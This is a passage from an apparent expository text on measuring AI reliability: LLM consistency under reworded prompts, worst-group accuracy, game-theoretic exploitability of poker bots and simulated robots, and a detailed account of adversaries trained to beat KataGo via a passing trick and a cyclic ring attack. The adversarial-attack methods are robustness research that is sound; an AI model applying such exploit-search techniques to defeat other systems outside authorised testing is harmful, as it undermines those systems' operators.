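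Another objection is that consistency is not always good. For example, a brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is a poor tool. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that testers drop or reweight measures that conflict with the agent's purpose.

### Small changes to an instruction

The robustness ratio for rewordings compares two averages, which hides some of the variation. If new wordings make a model pass as many questions it used to fail as fail questions it used to pass, its ratio is 1, although many users get a different result. To detect these changes, the tester has to group the wordings of each question and check whether the model passes all of them.

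Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured how reliably models follow instructions when the prompt varies. They extended IFEval, a benchmark of 541 instructions whose results a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Each test case now has ten prompts: the original, three rewordings, three versions with an additional harmless instruction, and three with a changed requirement or task. Their metric, reliable@k, is the share of test cases in which the model passes all *k* variants of the prompt, so reliable@1 is ordinary accuracy. One language model wrote the variants and another checked them. In a trial with 3,000 deliberately broken variants, the checker caught 2,997.

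The test covered 46 models, each set to pick the most likely next token every time. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model passed every prompt in the set.

| Model | Original only | Original and 3 rewordings | Original and 3 with an added instruction | Original and 3 with a changed requirement or task | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
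| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3 | 77.8 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 61.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5 was the most reliable model in the test, but it still scored 17.5 points lower on the full sets of ten prompts than on the original prompts. The models' ranking also changed. Google's Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original prompts and 7th on the full sets. One open model that beat it by seven points on the original prompts was only 1.6 points ahead on the full sets.

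Some of the drop occurs because a model must pass ten prompts instead of one. If GPT-5 had passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time, it would have passed all ten in only 66% of cases. It passed all ten in 78.4%, so its failures cluster in certain cases, as agent A's do. The clustering is stronger for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, which passed all ten in 22% of cases but would have done so in almost none if its passes were independent.

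The column for rewordings is the cleanest measure of inconsistency, because the other variants sometimes ask for something harder. In one example from Dong and colleagues, the original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words and the changed version asks for around 450. That is a narrower target, so a model may pass the first and fail the second just because the second is more difficult. Three rewordings alone lowered GPT-5's score by 5.5 points.

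An earlier experiment in the same paper varied only the length requirement. The researchers turned 48 of the prompts into templates and asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 for every length from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten, using "at least", "at most" and "around", for a total of 10,944 prompts. Even a small change, such as from "at most 600" to "at most 610", could make many cases fail, and results were most erratic for the "around" prompts. A benchmark that asks for only one length per prompt would not reveal this sensitivity.

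### Strict, average and any-wording accuracy

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, with sampling switched off, using only rewordings that keep a question's meaning. The questions came from two factual sets, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH-500. A language model wrote the rewordings, some of them in a set tone such as formal or casual, and each had to pass three filters. One removed rewordings that shared too many words with the original. In another, a language model judged whether the two questions meant the same thing, and in the third, a separate classifier checked that each question implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the question set.

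The researchers then calculated several accuracies from the model's answers to each original question and its accepted rewordings. Average accuracy is the mean over all the wordings. Strict accuracy counts a question only if the model answers every wording correctly, so it is an instance of the previous section's worst-result formula for harmless variation. Any-wording accuracy counts a question if the model answers at least one wording correctly. All figures in the table are percentages of questions.

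| Model and question set | Original wording | Average | Strict | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6 | 55.8 | 40.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2 | 61.3 | 44.1 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8 | 80.3 | 69.8 | 87.6 |

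Average accuracy differs from accuracy on the original wording by at most 7.3 points across all four question sets and 13 models, so a model's score depends little on which wording the benchmark's makers chose. The gap between average and strict accuracy is much larger. For GPT-4.1, it is 12 points on SimpleQA and 15 on TruthfulQA.

A model's accuracy can stay the same under rewording even when many of its answers change. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 got 16.9% of 385 TruthfulQA questions right in their original wording, and its most common answer across all wordings was also right on 16.9%. A robustness ratio would therefore give it a perfect score for rewording. Yet for 23% of the questions, the original answer and the most common answer fell into different categories (correct, incorrect or not attempted). The paper's rates imply that about 22 questions went from right to wrong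 and another 22 from wrong to right. The remaining 45 or so moved between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer.

Faghih and colleagues interpret any-wording accuracy as an estimate of what a model has learned but does not reliably retrieve. They argue that a model rarely answers an open question correctly by luck, so one correct answer is good evidence of knowledge. This is persuasive for a question about a person's date of birth, but weaker where only a few answers are plausible, because a model that guesses differently on each of eight wordings has a fair chance of being right once. GPT-4.1 answered at least one rewording correctly for 45% of the TruthfulQA questions it got wrong in their original form. Pure memorisation of the original text would not produce that result, which weakens the explanation that benchmark scores come from models memorising the published questions.

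Some of the gap may come from the method rather than the models, because some rewordings may have changed the meaning of the question. When Faghih and colleagues required a second, stronger model, GPT-5, to agree that each GSM8K rewording was equivalent, the share of questions whose typical answer differed from the original fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. For GPT-3.5 it stayed at about 13%. They take this as confirmation that their conclusions hold, and it does support them for the weaker models. For the strongest models, a third to a half of the apparent instability disappeared under the stricter filter, though part of that drop may be due to the smaller number of rewordings.

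The other weakness is that switching off sampling does not guarantee identical outputs, as the Thinking Machines experiment with the Feynman question and the five-run tests at Princeton showed. Some of what looks like sensitivity to wording may be variation that would also appear if the same wording went in twice. A tester can easily separate the two by running the original wording as many times as there are rewordings. If strict accuracy over eight rewordings is 58% and pass^8 on the original is 70%, then wording accounts for the 12-point difference, and the other 30 points of failure would have occurred without any rewording.

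The paper's strict accuracies for the mathematics problems are harder to use because it reports GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on GSM8K as 70.0% in one place and 87.2% in another. The factual sets do not have this inconsistency.

Among six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones changed their answers less often, and all six changed theirs less often when they reasoned at length first. With reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 26 points of strict accuracy on TruthfulQA, against 17 points on the original wording, but the number of usable questions fell from 388 to 275, so the two rows in the table do not cover the same questions. The result for model size seems to conflict with the Princeton finding that larger models are often less consistent, but the tasks differ. An agent's task can be completed in many ways, while a factual question has one short answer,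 so a larger model has more room to vary between runs on the agent's task.

Adding wordings lowers strict accuracy and raises any-wording accuracy, even if the model stays the same. Reports of either figure should therefore include the number of wordings per question, which averaged about eight for GSM8K in this study.

### The weakest group

Strict accuracy scores each question by its worst result. Worst-group accuracy, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to their bird classifiers, is the lowest average among groups of questions. The bird photographs came with labelled groups, but for language models the tester has to choose the groups. Questions can reasonably be grouped by language, subject, kind of customer or difficulty, and each choice can produce a different weakest group for the same model.

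In the instruction-following results of Dong and colleagues, the three kinds of altered prompt can serve as groups. GPT-5 scores lowest on prompts with an added instruction (86.5%) and highest on rewordings (90.4%). Gemma-3-27B and GPT-3.5 Turbo score lowest on prompts with changed requirements, at 70.2% and 37.8%. The developers of these models would need to fix different things, which the single figure for all ten prompts doesn't show.

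Tasks can also be grouped by difficulty. GAIA sorts its questions into three levels by the number of steps they need, and Rabanser and colleagues found that every model's accuracy dropped with each level. The gap between the best and the weaker models was widest at the hardest level. Consistency did not follow the same pattern, and some models became more consistent on harder questions, probably because they failed them every time. The group with the worst consistency would therefore sometimes be the medium or easy questions, and a reader who saw only the worst-group consistency figure might conclude that the model does best on the hard ones.

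Faghih and colleagues point out that wording may differ between groups of users, because people vary in dialect, background and how well they know the language. A model that is sensitive to phrasing would then perform systematically worse for some groups than for others. Their method already labels some rewordings by tone, so a tester who uses it can compute accuracy separately for formal and casual questions without any further runs. Measuring the effect of dialect or of writing in a second language would require wordings from actual speakers, because casual English generated by a language model is a poor substitute.

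The tester should choose the groups before looking at the results and include enough tasks in each. For a group of 50 tasks with a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the lowest-scoring of several groups will look weak partly by chance. Running each task five times gives less information about the group than 250 different tasks would, and if every run of a task gives the same result, the repeats add none.

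Repeated runs show how a modest difference between groups grows when the agent has to succeed every time. Suppose the refund agent handles each English request correctly 97% of the time and each Portuguese one 90% of the time, a difference of 7 points. The chance that all five of five runs succeed (pass^5) is then 86% for English and 59% for Portuguese, a difference of 27 points. A Portuguese-speaking customer who returns something every few months is therefore more likely to run into a failure than the averages suggest.

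## Measuring how exploitable a game-playing agent is

Repeated runs and reworded questions show how an agent handles ordinary variation, but they reveal its worst case only by chance. In a game, an opponent can deliberately search for that case. Game theory defines exactly how much such an opponent could gain, and researchers have calculated or estimated this amount for poker programs, simulated robots and Go programs.

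### The value of a game and the best response

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Go is an example if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and so is two-player poker if the payoff is the number of chips won. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves, and it can include chance, as when a poker player bluffs one time in five. Let $u(\sigma,\tau)$ be the average payoff to a player who uses strategy σ against an opponent who uses τ.

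A best response to σ is an opponent's strategy that makes $u(\sigma,\tau)$ as small as possible. The payoff that remains is the worst-case performance of σ when the set *S* contains every legal opponent. The value of the game, *v*, is the highest worst case that any strategy can guarantee:

$$v=\max_{\sigma}\min_{\tau}u(\sigma,\tau)$$

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define exploitability as the shortfall from that value:

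$$\varepsilon(\sigma)=v-\min_{\tau}u(\sigma,\tau)$$

A strategy with zero exploitability earns at least *v* on average against anyone. If both players use such strategies, neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Nobody knows *v* for most large games, and one seat often has an advantage, such as moving first. But if the players swap seats after every game, the value averaged over both seats is zero, so exploitability is the average amount that a best response wins.

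Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors, choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The value of the game is 0, and a player can guarantee it by picking each move at random a third of the time. The agent averages 0 against that random player, as everyone does. Against an opponent who always plays paper, it loses with rock half the time and wins with scissors a quarter of the time, for an average of −0.25. It averages 0 against constant rock and 0.25 against constant scissors. An opponent who mixes moves gets a weighted average of these results, so they cannot do better than constant paper. The agent's exploitability is therefore 0.25.

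The gap between average and worst-case performance can be larger than the agent's exploitability, because it also includes what the agent wins from weak opponents. If half the test opponents play at random and half always play scissors, the agent averages +0.125, which looks better than perfect play, and the gap is 0.375.

### Why ratings miss the weakness

A tournament result is an average over the opponents that entered, so if none of them favours paper, the rock-heavy agent's weakness doesn't lower its score. Ratings such as Elo, which is used in chess, have another problem. They give each player one number and predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. This works only if strength is transitive, meaning that when A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C.

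In a non-transitive set of players, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No ratings can fit these results, since A would have to be rated above B, B above C, and C above A. If the three play each other equally often, they end up with equal ratings, although each loses to one of the others every time. Go has such a cycle, in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat Wang and colleagues' adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

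### What a trained opponent can prove

A tester can search for a best response by freezing the agent and training an opponent against it. The frozen agent's replies become part of the environment, so the opponent faces a one-player learning problem whose perfect solution is a best response. Real training falls short of that solution. However, no opponent playing legal moves can win more on average than a best response would, so the trained opponent's average winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

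The bound can be loose. A tester who tried only rock and scissors against the rock-heavy agent would at best break even and would report a bound of 0, although the true figure is 0.25. A search can prove that an agent has a weakness, but it may also find none simply because the search was poor.

In games that end in a win or a loss, with players swapping seats, if an opponent wins a share *w* of its games against an agent, the agent's exploitability is at least 2*w* − 1. Wang and colleagues' 97% win rate therefore implies an exploitability of at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. If the opponent wins less than half its games, the bound is negative and gives no information.

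### Exact and approximate answers in poker

Johanson and colleagues calculated exactly how exploitable agents are in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The game is small compared with other games people play, but it has 9.17 × 10^17 states. The usual way to find a best response is to work back from the end of the game, visiting every state once and keeping the best action at each decision. At three billion states a second, that would take about ten years.

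The researchers sped up the calculation by working through the game as an onlooker would see it, with only the bets and the shared cards visible. At each point they evaluated all of a player's possible private hands together, up to 1,326 of them, instead of looking up the opponent's strategy again for each hand. They also merged situations that differ only by interchangeable suits and split the work into 24,570 independent pieces. One calculation then took 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

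"Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games" measured the exploitability of programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of two forced bets) per game. A strong professional aims to win at least 50 thousandths per game.

| Program | Result against the top-ranked program | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
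| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper (top-ranked) | – | 300 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |
| Folding every hand | – | 750 |

The top-ranked program was more than twice as exploitable as one it narrowly beat. PULPO won that year's event for the largest total winnings but was among the most exploitable programs, because its designers accepted that weakness in exchange for bigger wins against poor players. Johanson and colleagues doubt that a real opponent could win as much as the exploitability figures indicate without knowing the program's complete strategy in advance. The figures assume an attacker with white-box access and unlimited computation.

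In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of chips they have, and the game has over 10^160 decision points, too many to calculate exploitability exactly. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed a substitute that takes less computation, called local best response. It requires the probability that the program would take each action with each private hand. After every action, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hand the program may hold. It then picks the available bet with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards.

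Even this short-sighted opponent won heavily against the four competition programs tested. With 97.5% confidence, each was exploitable for more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand, over four times what it would lose by folding every hand. Among the top three programs of 2016, the winning margin was less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand in every match.

The size of the bound depended a good deal on the search settings. Against Slumbot, the runner-up in 2016, local best response won 763 per hand when it could bet from the start with 56 possible bet sizes. It won 3,763 when it had to wait until the third of the four betting rounds to bet, because betting early had driven Slumbot to fold before putting much money in the pot. In another test, local best response lost 536 per hand to a program that a full best response, limited to the same few bet sizes, could beat by 90.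 The local result alone would have given a tester no evidence of any weakness. With more bet sizes, local best response won 2,403 against the same program.

This also makes the bounds less reliable for judging which program is harder to exploit. Act1, which finished third in 2016, had the lowest bound of the four, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. But a better search might find larger losses for Act1 than for Slumbot, so the ranking is only probable.

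### Adversaries against simulated robots

Local best response relies on knowledge of poker. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) instead used general-purpose reinforcement learning to train adversaries against simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. These victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps, and each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but not its weights.

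In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finishing line. The blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47% of games. The adversary won 86%. It fell down and stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. A blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the adversary's success. The blocker's side could gain 39 percentage points by changing its strategy, so the original pair had not been at a Nash equilibrium.

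The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. This runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, but it lost 78% of games against the ordinary blocker, more than when it could see the blocker's position. Which version of the runner is better therefore depends on the blocker, although one might expect the more skilled player to win against everyone.

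The search was less successful in other games. In a sumo match between humanoid robots, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It won 62% and 45% of games against two of the three victims, less than ordinary opponents did. The search did badly with four-legged robots, whose joints give an adversary fewer ways to affect what the victim observes. The low win rates could mean either that those victims are more robust or that the search missed their weaknesses. Retraining the runner against its adversary cut that adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but a new adversary then won at least as often as the original had.

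### A learned best response to AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that combines a neural network with search, learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against DeepMind's replica of AlphaZero. The opponent learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, but its search used the replica's network to predict the replica's replies.

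The method was first tested in several small games, where the exact best response can be calculated. Against players that moved at random, it earned at least 95% of what an exact best response earns. It did less well in a large game. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, it won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand, about a third of what local best response, with hand-chosen restrictions on its betting, had won from the original.

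Timbers and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero in Go that differed in how they had learned to estimate who was winning. One version won about 77% of its games against the other. The learned opponent won about 40% of its games against this stronger version and only about 20% against the weaker one. The researchers conclude that the weaker version was less exploitable. This is a reasonable guess, but the learned opponent won less than half its games against either version, so the comparison shows only how well one training method did against each.

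A different training schedule worked much better. The opponent first trained against a victim that examined one position per move, then against victims that examined 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues report results of "around 90%" with this schedule. From the training curves in the same paper, Wang and colleagues read a win rate of 90% against the victim without search and 65% against the victim that examined 800 positions per move. They estimate that the 800-position victim plays at least as well as a top-200 professional. By the formula above, the exploitability of these two victims is at least 0.8 and 0.3, respectively.

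Even if someone could calculate the true exploitability of Go programs, it would barely help show which is safer. If a program always makes the same move in the same position, a best response either beats it every time or never gains anything, so its exploitability is 1 unless it plays perfectly from the winning side. The effort needed to find the weakness is more informative, which is the idea behind the training-compute robustness of Tseng and colleagues. In Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game, Timbers and colleagues found that a partly trained program and one that always folds had almost the same exploitability, 1.01 and 1, but the partly trained one was harder for the learned opponent to exploit. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searches simulated football for match situations in which a strong program does worse than a reference program would.

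### Why self-play does not remove the weaknesses

There is a good argument that self-play should produce programs that cannot be exploited. Suppose training arrives at a strategy that is a best response to itself. Averaged over both seats, it earns zero against itself, and no opponent can do better against it than a best response, so no opponent can gain anything on average. If the strategy does have a weakness, a copy can learn to win by attacking that weakness, and training on those losses will remove it.

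In fictitious play, one idealised form of self-play, each player repeatedly plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In a zero-sum game, these averages provably approach a Nash equilibrium. A related method has succeeded in practice in limit hold'em, which, according to Lisý and Bowling, the program Cepheus essentially solved in 2015 using over 900 processor-years and 11 terabytes of storage.

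Practical self-play departs from the theorem in several ways. A learner that responds only to its own latest version can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Adding old versions as opponents helps, but the robots trained this way still lost. Old versions of one program tend to resemble each other, and Gleave and colleagues suggest training against a larger, more varied population instead.

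Self-play training in practice makes small adjustments to an agent and never computes a full best response. It can settle on a strategy that no small change improves, even though a very different strategy would easily beat it. An adversary that starts from random play can find that strategy because it does not start close to the agent's own. An opponent can also use legal moves, even bad ones, to reach kinds of positions that self-play seldom produces.

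Most poker programs solve a simplified game that groups similar hands together. Johanson and colleagues followed two programs through training and found that exploitability in the full game fell quickly and then slowly rose, even as it kept falling in the simplified game.

Wang and colleagues' adversary beats KataGo without being a very strong player itself. They point out that this is a counterexample to the 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. If that argument held, the circling would be confined to early training, and a program as strong as KataGo should lose only to very strong opponents.

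## Training an opponent to beat the Go program KataGo

Wang and colleagues found two ways to make KataGo lose. The first depends on the rules a computer uses to score a finished game.

### The rules of Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, which players call eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

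A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores a point for every crossing they occupy or surround. White, who moves second, also gets a bonus, which was 6.5 points in these games.

At the end of a game, people usually agree on which stones are dead, meaning that their owner could not save them if play continued, and remove them before counting, without playing out the captures. Computers need a rule that doesn't depend on agreement, and the usual one is Tromp-Taylor scoring. It counts every stone left on the board as alive, and an empty region scores only if all the stones around it are the same colour. A single black stone inside White's territory can therefore prevent White from scoring any of the empty points connected to it. KataGo uses a slightly less strict version, which first removes a player's stones from territory surrounded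 by an opposing group that the player could not capture even if the opponent passed on every turn.

### KataGo's network and search

David Wu released KataGo in 2019. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo can pick its moves straight from these probabilities, which amounts to playing without search. Usually it also runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. Each step of the search starts at the current position and walks forward through positions it has already examined. At a position *x* where it is KataGo's turn, the walk moves to whichever next position *c* has the highest value of

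$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average winning estimate over *c* and all the positions examined beyond it, π(*c*) is the network's probability for the move, *S* counts the visits to a position and its continuations, and α sets the weight on exploration. The second term is large for a move that the network rates as likely but the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the search visits that move more. On the opponent's turns, the walk applies the same rule from the opponent's side. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages along the path. After a set number of visits, KataGo generally plays the most visited move.

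KataGo learned by playing games against itself. Training shifted its neural network's move probabilities towards the moves KataGo's search preferred, and the network's estimates of the chance of winning towards the actual results of the games.

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network that had a settled rating in 2022. They estimate that without search it plays like a weak professional, with a rating of about 2,738 on a website that ranks professionals. With 8 search visits per move, its rating is about 3,063, which is within the world's top 500. With more than 128 visits, it is stronger than any human. At 512 visits its rating is about 4,500, against 3,845 for the top human player, a gap that corresponds to winning about 98% of games.

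These ratings come mostly from a chain of games between programs, starting with ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. This method assumes that strength is transitive, which the adversary's results contradict, so the ratings are best read as estimates of strength against ordinary opponents.

### Training the adversary

The researchers reused most of KataGo's training procedure. The adversary starts with random weights because gray-box access doesn't allow copying the victim's. A random start also makes training more likely to explore strange strategies instead of just producing a stronger Go player. The adversary's network has 6 processing blocks, compared with the victim's 40, and uses about a fiftieth as much arithmetic to evaluate a position.

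The adversary plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from positions where it is about to move, because training on KataGo's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it.

The adversary also searches, with 600 visits per move. Wherever it is KataGo's turn in the search, the software queries KataGo's network and draws a reply from its move probabilities. An ordinary search would predict these replies with the adversary's own network, which plays nothing like KataGo. Sampling from KataGo's network predicts KataGo's moves well when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. A more accurate variant runs a complete KataGo search at each of those points, but against a victim with 4,096 visits, one move by the adversary could take about 2.5 million visits. Wang and colleagues used the simpler version for training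 and for most tests.

An adversary that loses every game learns slowly, so its training starts against weak versions of KataGo. For the first attack, the adversary faced six KataGo networks in turn, beginning with one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and moved to the next whenever it won more than half its games. It still learned from games it lost, because KataGo's training method also has the network predict details such as which player will own each point at the end of the game.

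The second attack trained its adversary in 28 stages, starting against a tiny early network that did not search and ending against the strongest network searching 131,072 positions per move. Once the adversary faced victims that searched, it had to win 75% of its games to advance.

### The passing trick

Training the first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days. A GPU-day here is one day of computing on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor. KataGo's training had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the adversary needed at most about 0.13% as much computing. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search.

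The adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board. It places a few stones that human players would consider dead inside KataGo's area, then passes. KataGo passes too, and the game ends. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, those stones stay on the board and KataGo doesn't score the empty points around them, so the adversary wins with its corner.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move in each game, its network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

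Some much cruder opponents also won games. One that placed random stones around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against the same network, mostly because White receives bonus points. An older KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that made random legal moves.

A little search is enough to stop this attack. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. When the adversary also simulated KataGo's search, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and it could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 or more.

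### The objection about scoring

The first version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), contained only the passing trick, and many Go players dismissed it. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, critics pointed out that KataGo wins these games under any rules that people use, because human players would agree to remove the scattered stones. KataGo exists mainly for people to play against and learn from, so on this view it was right to pass, and the adversary won on a technicality. One participant praised KataGo for doing what people care about in Go instead of following the computer rules literally.

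Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and was set to use. The network receives the current rules as part of its input, and the rules used in these games were at least as common in its training as any others. KataGo also has an option to pass early to suit human opponents, but the researchers had switched it off.

Some critics attributed the result to a small difference between the training rules and the test rules. One of them withdrew this claim after working out that KataGo would have lost under its training rules too, because its territory in the sample games was not secure enough for the difference to matter.

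The effect of search also counts against the objection. If KataGo had been playing for the human score, looking further ahead would not have changed its decision to pass. But KataGo needs only a few visits to examine what happens if the adversary also passes, and it then plays on. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) add in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that KataGo has no built-in notion of how humans play, so its safety under human scoring is largely luck.

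The critics were right that the trick had little practical importance, because few people run KataGo with so little search that the trick works. The 2022 version of the paper reported a win rate above 50% against a KataGo that searched enough to be nearly superhuman. According to a participant in the thread, Wu could not reproduce this and found that even a tiny amount of search stopped KataGo from making the passes that lost it the game. The later version of the paper retested the trick with settings closer to those of real matches, and its results agree with Wu's.

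Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until its only legal moves were inside its own secure territory. The first adversary lost all 1,600 of its games against the patched version. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly in ordinary play. The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

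But the patch created a new weakness. In a seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones, the right move is often to pass, which the patched program cannot do. In a side experiment, an adversary that started from the weights of an early KataGo network learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched version consistently but lost to the original. Testing the patch only against the old attack would not have revealed this weakness.

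### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues next repeated the main training run against the patched program. Training this second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14.0% of KataGo's training compute. It played 1.01 million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 56.6 million, but the games took a lot of compute because its later opponents searched heavily. This adversary wins by capturing a large, ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones instead of using the passing trick.

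| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | original | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as many visits in its matches against professionals. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the 95% confidence interval around 72% runs from roughly 58% to 84%, and the drop from 82% could be due to chance. The overall decline with more search is better supported, because it also appears at lower visit counts, where more games were played.

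The adversary could also have won more of its games against KataGo at a million visits. It lost nine of 50, and in five of those it blundered after reaching a winning position. When the researchers made it simulate KataGo's search in those five positions, it found the right move in every one, though it needed between 10 and 100,000 simulated visits, depending on the position.

Kellin Pelrine, an expert Go player on the team, analysed a typical win by the adversary against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. The adversary's first moves were so poor that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10, and a strong human in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 the adversary began building a small square group in one quarter of the board that looked dead, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded KataGo's surrounding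 stones, which had joined into a ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with straightforward moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. After that it could no longer save the ring, and it lost the game.

In games like this, KataGo's network typically estimates its win probability at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

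The winning margins tend to be large because the adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page of sample games from the non-profit where several of the researchers work, lists eight games against KataGo at 10 million visits. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

The result of a test like this can depend heavily on how long the adversary is trained. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary consistently beat KataGo playing without search by capturing large groups with few liberties, a different method from the cyclic attack. At that stage it won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and a tester who had stopped there would have concluded that a moderate amount of search made KataGo safe. The cyclic attack became the adversary's main strategy at around 270 million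 steps, but the adversary struggled against opponents that used search until nearly 500 million. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits after using 4.7% as much compute as KataGo's training had used, and 94% after using 7.6%.

A much weaker network from early in KataGo's training resisted the finished attack better than the strongest one did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the weaker network also failed to recognise the trap, but made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the ring.

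### Why a ring of stones misleads the network

Wu explained his theory in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post from 2023. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board receives information only from the points next to it. To count the liberties of a large group, the network must pass partial counts from stone to stone over many layers. Adding up these counts gives the right answer for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the counts can keep going round and include the same liberties two or three times, so the network treats a group that is nearly out of liberties as safe.

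The post's author doubted that this was the full explanation, because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring. When he edited positions to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo no longer misjudged them.

In a similar test, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone, which broke a ring without changing the life or death of any stones or the best next move. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards very differently. In the strongest network, the difference was clearest in a few channels of the 26th of its roughly 40 layers. The test shows that the ring causes the error, but it doesn't confirm the double counting. Wu was more than 70% confident that the general picture is right.

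He also estimated that such rings occur naturally in fewer than one in a thousand games. A counting method that fails only on rings would therefore have almost no effect on the network's results in self-play, much as errors on waterbirds on land lowered the bird classifiers' average accuracy only slightly.

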